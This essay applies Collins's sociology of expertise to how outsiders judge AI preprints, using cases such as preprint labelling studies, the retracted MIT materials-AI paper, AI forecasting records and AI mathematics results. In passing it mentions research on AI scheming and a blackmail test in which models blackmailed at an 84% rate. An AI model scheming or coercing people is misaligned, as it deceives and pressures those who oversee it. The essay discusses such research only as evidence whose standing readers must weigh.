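Experiments on attitudes have had similar results. Ratcliff (2024) showed American adults news stories about COVID research and found that disclosing its preprint status did not change their opinion of the story or of vaccines, probably because most participants did not take the disclosure as a sign that the science was preliminary. Wicke (2025), in *Preprints in COVID 19 news coverage*, tested 837 students and 431 other adults with a story about booster vaccines. Participants noticed the disclosure, but it had no direct effect on their trust in the article or the scientist, or on whether they intended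 to get a booster. Some may have had good reasons to want the booster that did not depend on one study.

A better explanation of the label might help readers understand it, but would not tell them how specialists regard a paper. Weber's 1996 paper appeared in a journal, so a reporter following the guidelines would have had nothing to disclose. In AI, the label is too common to separate strong work from weak. Apple's paper on reasoning models and Lawsen's joke reply were both unreviewed when they spread, and an honest reporter would have attached the same warning to each. Peer review did not prevent misreading either, since headline writers misused DeepSeek's $294,000 figure after *Nature* published it.

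Bastian no longer worries about routinely distinguishing preprints from journal articles, because many preprints are good and many journal articles are poor. She argues that journalists should vet a study before writing about it, even if they include a caveat. This seems right, although vetting a study is harder than adding a caveat.

### Asking an outside researcher

*Science in motion* (Fleerackers, Moorhead and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 19 health and science journalists about how they vetted preprints. The journalists read the methods critically, compared the findings with other studies, and sent papers to scientists who had not worked on them. One thought a responsible story needed comments from about ten specialists. Another described a homemade peer review that took a day or two.

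Many journalists felt unable to judge the research on their own, and one said that even a doctorate in the field often did not provide the right expertise for a particular paper. Another doubted that journalists could always tell a good preprint from a bad one, and admitted that the decision partly came down to "gut feeling". Fleerackers and colleagues note that journalists said they labelled preprints more consistently than other researchers had found in published stories, so they may also have overstated how thoroughly they checked the research.

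Outside comment is a promising remedy for the failure Collins describes, because a specialist can tell a reporter in one phone call that nobody in the field takes a paper seriously. But the reporter has to choose the specialist, and choosing well requires some of the knowledge the reporter lacks. When Mbeki chose his panel, he filled about half of it with dissidents.

AI reporters have drawn on a small group of experts. Ryazanov and colleagues summarize *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, the Reuters Institute's 2019 study of 30 years of British and American coverage. According to their summary, the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space, and experts with industry ties had an advantage over those at universities. The study predates ChatGPT, and the group may have widened since.

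A famous researcher is easy to find but may not follow the specialty in question. Even an experienced physicist from another field saw nothing suspicious when he looked up Clapham. An AI reporter who asks a celebrated computer scientist about a paper on scheming could get an equally uninformed opinion, and readers would be unable to tell.

Fleerackers suggested to The Journalist's Resource that reporters ask a preprint's authors who could evaluate it well. That should turn up someone who knows the subject, but the authors have a reason to recommend a friend. Weber, for example, could have sent a reporter to his collaborators in Rome. Some journalists in the 2022 interviews relied on Britain's Science Media Centre, which circulates experts' comments on new studies. This saves time but leaves the choice of experts to the centre.

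Reporters could also change the question they ask, much as Collins did in his survey about Clapham's paper. They could ask a few unconnected AI researchers whether they have read a paper, whether their colleagues are discussing it, and whether they plan to use it. If the researchers all know the paper and none of them takes it seriously, the reporter has learned something that was not in the text. If none of them has heard of it, the paper may just be new.

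This would work less well when researchers still disagree. On the blackmail test, a reporter who called Summerfield's group would probably have heard a different assessment from one who called researchers at Anthropic. Asking each group how many of their colleagues disagree would at least reveal the dispute.

There seems to be no experiment on whether stories with outside comment describe a paper's standing more accurately. *Disappointment or hype?* comes closest. It found that stories were more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. But a more positive story isn't necessarily less accurate, and journalists may look for independent critics mainly when they already have doubts. The researchers they call may also not be well prepared. *NLP Meets the World* (2025), a set of recommendations for language technology researchers, says these researchers receive little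 support in dealing with the press.

### Expert syntheses and lessons for outsiders

A report that many experts write together saves readers from having to choose which experts to ask. The best-known example in AI is the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition came out in January 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, about 100 experts contributed, and 30 countries nominated members of an advisory panel. It summarizes research on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI without recommending particular policies. Involving so many people and governments makes it harder for one company or campaign to pick the experts.

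The field still has no recognized authority to settle disputes. Tran and colleagues cite Bengio's report, but they list the lack of a single body that could form an expert consensus as one of the difficulties of regulating AI.

Syntheses also take time. Physicists had disbelieved Weber for about three years before Tyson and Giffard said so plainly in a review. METR's time-horizon chart is less than two years old, and METR has already had to add longer warnings about how to read it. A government that waited for a similar review of an AI result might not get it until several newer models had replaced the ones it covered.

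A synthesis may not help with a particular paper, because reviewers usually leave out work they have discounted. An official who cannot find a preprint in the International AI Safety Report does not know whether the experts rejected it, overlooked it, or finished writing before it appeared. Tyson and Giffard helped outsiders by rejecting Weber's claim by name. The experts who write AI syntheses could do the same for claims that are popular in the press but have little support among researchers. This would probably start some arguments, and it could give a weak paper more attention than it deserves.

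Collins suggested that scientists explain some of their criteria to the public. No one appears to have tested this on journalists or officials. The research on labels gives some reason to doubt that it would work, because even a direct explanation of "preprint" did not help people define the word. But a sentence in a news story teaches little, and people who read research for work may have more reason to learn.

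Some of the eight grounds on which physicists rejected Clapham's paper depend on knowing the journal, so teachers could not simply reuse them for new AI preprints, which have none. It would be more useful to teach people to ask whether a model could have trained on the test questions, whether anyone outside the company has seen the data, and whether a forecast gives a median or a mode. METR's note on the limits of its chart is already a lesson of this kind. Such lessons go out of date, and they help readers judge evidence more than find out what a field thinks of it. Weinel's criteria come closer to showing what a field thinks, since one of them is whether specialists are still arguing, but an official who uses them has to find the right specialists.

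A trial would not be difficult to arrange. Researchers could collect AI preprints on the same subjects, some respected by specialists and some ignored, and ask officials and journalists to guess the standing of each. Half of the participants would first be taught the criteria specialists use, and the rest could be taught afterwards. The first round of guesses would also show how often such readers misjudge a paper's standing, which has not yet been measured.

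## When insiders are wrong and outsiders are right

An official who correctly guessed how specialists regard every preprint would still be wrong whenever the specialists were. Collins accepts this in his 2011 working paper, writing that experts who judge papers the way the physicists judged Clapham's are certain to be wrong sometimes. He argues that "the policy problem is resolvable even if the science problem is not," and defends the experts' consensus only as a guide for people who have to act.

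Specialists can't avoid such mistakes by giving everyone a full hearing. Most radical ideas are wrong and checking them takes time, so specialists ignore nearly all of them and will occasionally ignore a good one. Scientists get most of their work done within shared assumptions, but a field stagnates if nobody ever overturns any of them. Collins calls this the "essential tension", a phrase borrowed from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn.

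AI researchers were once widely wrong about neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between simple units. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, recalls that the idea dates from the 1950s and 1960s. Marvin Minsky and others who preferred to program computers with explicit rules persuaded the field that neural networks were a dead end. Language models such as ChatGPT are neural networks, so an outsider who had followed AI researchers' advice in those years about what not to read would have skipped the beginnings of today's AI.

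The consensus against neural networks would still have been a good guide for a company that wanted to buy a working system at the time. Collins attributes their revival to huge increases in cheap computing power, which nobody could have bought in 1970. A research funder was in a different position, because an idea that specialists dismiss may never get the money needed to show that it works. Even Weber's claims, which physicists rejected, had some value for research. Collins points out that the billion-dollar search for gravitational waves grew out of them.

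Deferring to a consensus makes more sense when acting on existing knowledge, as Mbeki's government had to with AZT, than when choosing what to investigate. A regulator who must decide this month whether a company may release a model also has to act on existing knowledge. A foundation that funds AI safety research is choosing what to investigate, so it has more reason to back a few ideas that most specialists ignore.

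### Which community to ask

Collins's defence also assumes that a consensus exists. Physicists had one about Weber by 1975. Machine-learning academics, company staff, AI ethics scholars and alignment researchers have none on whether advanced AI threatens humanity, and they disagree even about which questions deserve attention. Baum (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, describes the choice between near-term and long-term concerns as hotly contested.

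Someone who joins one of these groups will learn its opinions. A writer for the newsletter Understanding AI attended The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, and found many attendees "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that human-level AI is coming soon. Kokotajlo ran a role-playing exercise, and Nate Soares, who believes that superintelligent AI will kill everyone, gave a talk. People who think AI is practically useless were less well represented. Someone who went to such meetings for years would probably become fluent in the arguments about AI takeover and learn which critics to skip, while someone who spent those years in a university machine-learning department might learn to skip the takeover papers. The newsletter's account is one writer's impression of one event, though, and nobody seems to have surveyed what each group reads and ignores.

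Collins is right that papers can leave out how specialists regard them. This is true whether there is one group of specialists or four, and with four an outsider has more to find out. But outsiders can't follow his advice to rely on the consensus, because there isn't one. His definition of an expert doesn't help them choose between the groups either, since people can learn the ways of any of these groups from the inside.

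Collins and Thorne come close to acknowledging the problem. They set aside a category of policy-related sciences they call "post-normal", which depend so much on unpredictable human behaviour that experts will always have to rely heavily on judgement. Their example is the science of COVID lockdowns, which has to account for whether people will comply and how closing schools will affect children. They do not say where AI risk belongs, but it looks similar because forecasts of it depend on what companies and governments decide.

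Researchers who disagree completely about extinction could probably still agree on narrower claims, such as that DeepSeek's $5.6 million was not the full cost of its model, or that the 84% blackmail rate does not describe ordinary use. Physicists' consensus about Weber was also narrow. Neutrino physicists considered his new ideas years after gravitational-wave physicists had stopped believing in his detections. An official will therefore learn more by asking several groups about a particular claim than by asking any of them whether to worry about AI.

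### The MIT preprint

Contact with a community can also mislead its own members. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a preprint on arXiv about an unnamed large American company. He wrote that the company had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 scientists who develop new materials. He reported that with the tool they discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more prototypes, and that the best scientists gained the most.

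Two of the best-known economists who study AI and work praised the paper in The Wall Street Journal. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel prize, called it "fantastic", and David Autor said he was "floored". Both taught at MIT and knew the student. He had presented the work at a lunchtime seminar there in June, with Acemoglu in the audience. In November he presented it at the National Bureau of Economic Research, where it was well received. The same month, somebody cited it in testimony to Congress.

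Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who had led machine-learning teams at Amazon, raised the alarm. He emailed Acemoglu and Autor on 5 January to question the paper's integrity, according to *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, a November 2025 Wall Street Journal article by Dugan and Lahart. The tool seemed to him too good for the date when the company had supposedly introduced it. He knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and couldn't see why either would keep such a success secret.

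The two professors looked into it and took the case to MIT's disciplinary committee in February. On 16 May, MIT stated in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked arXiv to withdraw the paper. Corning and 3M told the Journal that they had neither run the experiment nor shared data with him. Dugan and Lahart conclude that he appears to have invented the entire study. He has told other students that the data were real and that he faked only the agreement allowing him to use them. MIT has not published the outcome of its review, citing student privacy law.

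#### What readers could have noticed

The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a post by a blogger with a background in materials science, lists problems in the preprint's text. The company's scientists were spread fairly evenly over unrelated kinds of material, from metal alloys to biomaterials, which is true of very few firms. The preprint also used a single number to measure how new each material was. New alloys differ from older ones in different ways than new polymers do, so the scores would not be comparable without a sophisticated adjustment, which the preprint never mentions. One graph closely resembled one in a paper about drugs that Toner-Rodgers had cited.

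Some of the clues could be spotted without knowing materials science. *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, a post on the EA Forum, questions why a company would run such an ambitious experiment and then hand the data to a student, and why his supervisor was not a co-author. One table in the preprint marked an estimate of 0.195, with a standard error of 0.105, as significant at the 1% level. The estimate is only 1.86 times its standard error, and significance at that level normally requires a ratio of about 2.6. Anyone who remembered an introductory statistics course could have caught this, though honest researchers also make this kind of mistake.

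Most of these observations came after MIT's announcement, when people knew what to look for. The blogger admits to seeing the press coverage but not opening the preprint, because the result sounded reasonable. Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist, had expressed doubts when the paper first came out, but he questioned how anyone could define a "novel" material, not whether the experiment had happened.

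A defender of Collins could answer that economists were the wrong experts to ask. Acemoglu and Autor could judge the statistics and the economic argument but had no special knowledge of how a materials laboratory works. This is a good reply and fits what Elkan noticed, but it is less useful as advice, because a reporter with a paper about AI and productivity would naturally call a leading labour economist, as the Journal did. Contact with materials researchers did not expose the paper quickly either. In March 2025, while MIT was investigating, Toner-Rodgers presented it at a Materials Research Society workshop.

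The case also shows a risk of the trust that Collins values. He argues that research depends on small groups who meet face to face and rely on one another to tell the truth. Collins and Thorne give an example from the early days of a type of gas laser. Scientists who built one from the circuit diagram tended to leave a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser failed. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the laser, which worked because it kept the connecting lead short. Some of them did not know why it worked. People who accept their colleagues' practices on trust can learn things that nobody has written down, but they can also accept false data. Dugan and Lahart attribute Toner-Rodgers's success partly to a culture at MIT in which people took integrity for granted, which Elkan, as an outsider, had less reason to do.

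#### Four months of private doubt

The events between January and May support Collins much better. On 10 January, five days after Elkan's email, MIT's website published *Will AI help or hurt workers?*, in which Daniel (2025) wrote that Acemoglu and Autor had "raved about" the research. Four days later, The Atlantic's podcast Good on Paper released an episode on the research. On 27 March, the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, published a report that referred to the preprint, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. By then, a disciplinary committee had been reviewing the paper for weeks.

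A congressional researcher who read the preprint in March could not have known that the people whose opinion mattered most had stopped trusting it. They had not yet said so in public and were keeping a disciplinary matter confidential, so even a well-connected outsider might not have heard about it. The preprint's text had not changed, and the most recent public comments from its famous admirers were still enthusiastic.

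arXiv eventually removed the paper, and The Atlantic added a note to Good on Paper's *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025) giving arXiv's reasons. These were doubts about the data and incomplete ethics approval. Acemoglu and Autor had gone public because the preprint was still influencing discussions of AI and science, which is much the reason Collins gives for physicists' attacks on Weber in the 1980s.

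### How well AI experts forecast AI

Specialists' forecasts are a broader test of how often they misjudge ordinary questions in their field than one apparent fraud, because anyone can later compare forecasts with what happened. Todd (2026) made this comparison for the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

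| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
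| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

The forecast in the last row was the furthest off. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Less than two years later, OpenAI's AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd had given this kind of result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted such progress in mathematics. Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy", though he had recognized within days that the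 reply to Apple was a joke.

Although experts underestimated some things, most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or national income by now. Some specialists even expected too much. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75% (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It had the leading company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

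This record partly supports Collins, because people who work on AI forecast it better than skilled forecasters did. It also goes against the common advice that outsiders should discount what company leaders say because they are selling something. Todd reckons that a reader would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would arrive in six to 18. But he scored a single period in which progress sped up. Any such period favours optimists, and the same executives might have forecast badly in a slow one.

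Forecasting is also a different skill from knowing which papers a field believes. A machine-learning researcher could know very well which results her colleagues trust and still have guessed 2054. Collins's argument doesn't imply that years of conversation with specialists would let anyone forecast better than the specialists do.

### Outsiders who contribute

In *Impure Science* (1996), the sociologist Steven Epstein described how American AIDS activists changed the way researchers tested drugs. Many had no scientific training. They taught themselves the vocabulary of virology and statistics, went to conferences, argued with researchers, and eventually sat on committees that planned the trials. They objected, for example, to rules that excluded patients taking other medicines, and some researchers came to agree that such rules made trials less useful.

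Collins calls contributions like these immensely valuable but denies that laypeople made them. He thinks the activists had become experts through experience, so the popular term "lay expert" is a mistake. He says the same of the British sheep farmers studied by Brian Wynne, who understood their own land and animals better than the government scientists who advised them after Chernobyl. Collins regards such cases as exceptions whose special circumstances deserve study. He thinks people without qualifications can rarely make a technical contribution.

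This reply would explain nothing if Collins counted outsiders as experts just because they turned out to be right. He has to identify the experts before anyone knows the result. The activists pass this test because they had spent years talking to researchers and living with the disease or among people who had it. They would have had that experience even if all their proposals had failed. Mbeki also taught himself from technical papers, but he spoke only briefly with scientists who disagreed with his reading.

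Elkan is harder to fit into the five levels of specialist knowledge, which leave out how much someone can bring to a paper without belonging to the community that produced it. He read a paper from another discipline and saw what leading members of that discipline had missed. He knew what machine learning could do at the time and how companies behave when it works. Collins and Evans call skill carried over from one field to another "referred expertise", and the term describes him fairly well.

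Other successful outsiders needed even less. Peter Johnson and titotal found faults in the AI 2027 timelines model by examining it. The readers who corrected the arithmetic in Lawsen's joke didn't need to know what anyone in AI thought of it. Outsiders seem to do best when they can check a claim against something other than the field's opinion, such as a calculation or a fact about how companies operate. Weber's 1996 paper gave most readers nothing like that to check against.

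### Collins as an outsider to AI

Collins has written about AI for decades without working in it, so his record is a test of what an outsider can do. In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), he argued that deep learning, the technique behind modern neural networks, could never master human language because it only finds patterns in data. He thought a machine would have to take part in society, as a sociologist does when studying a community from the inside, and might even need some kind of body.

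He used Google Translate as evidence, translating English phrases into another language and back. "I field at short leg", which describes a position in cricket, came back intact from Hindi and Afrikaans, whose speakers play the game. From French it came back as "I plant with short leg". Baum, an American who knows very little about cricket, got a similarly garbled result with Chinese. He notes that even he could tell it was wrong, because "field" had turned from a verb into a noun.

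Baum's review was mixed. He thought the book was poorly connected to current AI, with little about the techniques and a short bibliography, about half of it Collins's own work. He also thought Collins wanted AI to operate more like gravitational-wave physics, and that this was bad advice for a field with such large effects on society. But he judged the argument about language "probably correct", and noted that Marcus and Ernest Davis had made it too. He disagreed with Collins about the need for immersion in society. In a survey that Baum and two colleagues published in 2011, most specialists in general AI had said a machine could probably manage with text or voice alone, and he suspected they were right.

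The specialists' guess has held up better than Collins's. Language models became fluent by learning from text, with no body and very little social interaction. Fortune (2026), in an excerpt from a book by Robert Wright, quotes a 2018 lecture in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that language systems worked much better when people built no knowledge of language into them, and that the systems ended up with a lot of it anyway. Collins had discussed neural networks with Hinton for his own book and still drew the wrong conclusion. By Collins's own theory, though, one discussion can't replace years among specialists.

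By 2024 Collins had conceded "startling improvements in language handling" and changed his objection. Children first learn to speak in a family, where adults call the same object by the same name every time. He speculated that this teaches a child what truth is. A language model starts with writing, most of it from an internet that contains every possible opinion, so it can be fluent without distinguishing true statements from false ones. When he asked ChatGPT about himself, it listed six books as his. One had the wrong title and date, one did not seem to exist, and two were other people's books with altered titles. He allowed that later models might acquire something like a childhood by learning to understand speech and recognize objects.

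Collins's change of mind is reasonable, and he is open about the progress that prompted it. Before him, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had predicted that no computer would beat a chess grandmaster. Collins argues that Dreyfus was less wrong than he seems, because he reasoned from what people knew at the time. But an official who had relied on either man's forecast would have been badly prepared.

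#### Original thought

In their 2026 paper, whose experiments used models from April 2025, Collins and Thorne also predicted that the technology was "not going to exceed human understanding". They wrote that language models had reached the level of a PhD student in searching the literature but not in original thought. They made an exception for what they call hypernormal science, such as molecular biology, where researchers agree so completely on methods that progress is a matter of solving set puzzles. They thought machines might contribute there because the work takes time and resources but not creativity.

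*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that Anthropic published a paper on 2 December 2026, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator T turns each vector in a space into another vector in that space. In a finite-dimensional complex space, T always rescales some nonzero vector v, so that Tv = λv for some number λ. The line through v is an invariant subspace, meaning T never moves a vector out of it. Mathematicians use such subspaces to break a complicated operator into simpler parts.

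In infinitely many dimensions, an operator may have no eigenvector. The operator that turns the sequence (a₁, a₂, a₃, …) into (0, a₁, a₂, …) has none, for example, but it still has invariant subspaces, such as the set of all sequences that begin with zero. For decades mathematicians tried to find out whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace apart from zero and the whole space. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Claude's paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator without such a subspace, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

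Collins and Thorne could reply that mathematics is hypernormal, since its rules are fixed and a computer can check a finished proof. That may be true of checking proofs, but they define hypernormal work as work that doesn't need creativity, and mathematicians had the same rules for decades without settling the question. If the problem counts as a set puzzle, solving set puzzles can take what most people would call original thought. Todd also reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

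They could also return to their argument that models depend on what people have already written. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result gives this some support. According to RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026), the company corrected its announcement to acknowledge Spanish researchers' contribution, and one of them said the method was theirs. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *El problema de Navier-Stokes, resuelto* (2026) names them as Diego Córdoba, who had worked on the problem for years, and his former student Luis Martínez Zoroa. Specialists in these equations probably recognized the method at once, but someone who read only the first announcement could not have known how much of the result was new. Still, human mathematicians also build on one another's methods, and nobody takes that as proof that they lack original ideas.

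None of this affects what Collins and Thorne say about whether a model can tell which papers a field has stopped believing, which remains the better-supported part of their argument. A model could solve a famous problem without knowing whom mathematicians trust. Collins's position outside the field also can't fully explain why he was wrong about original thought, because the AI researchers whose median forecast for a famous mathematical result was 2054 had the training and contacts he lacked.
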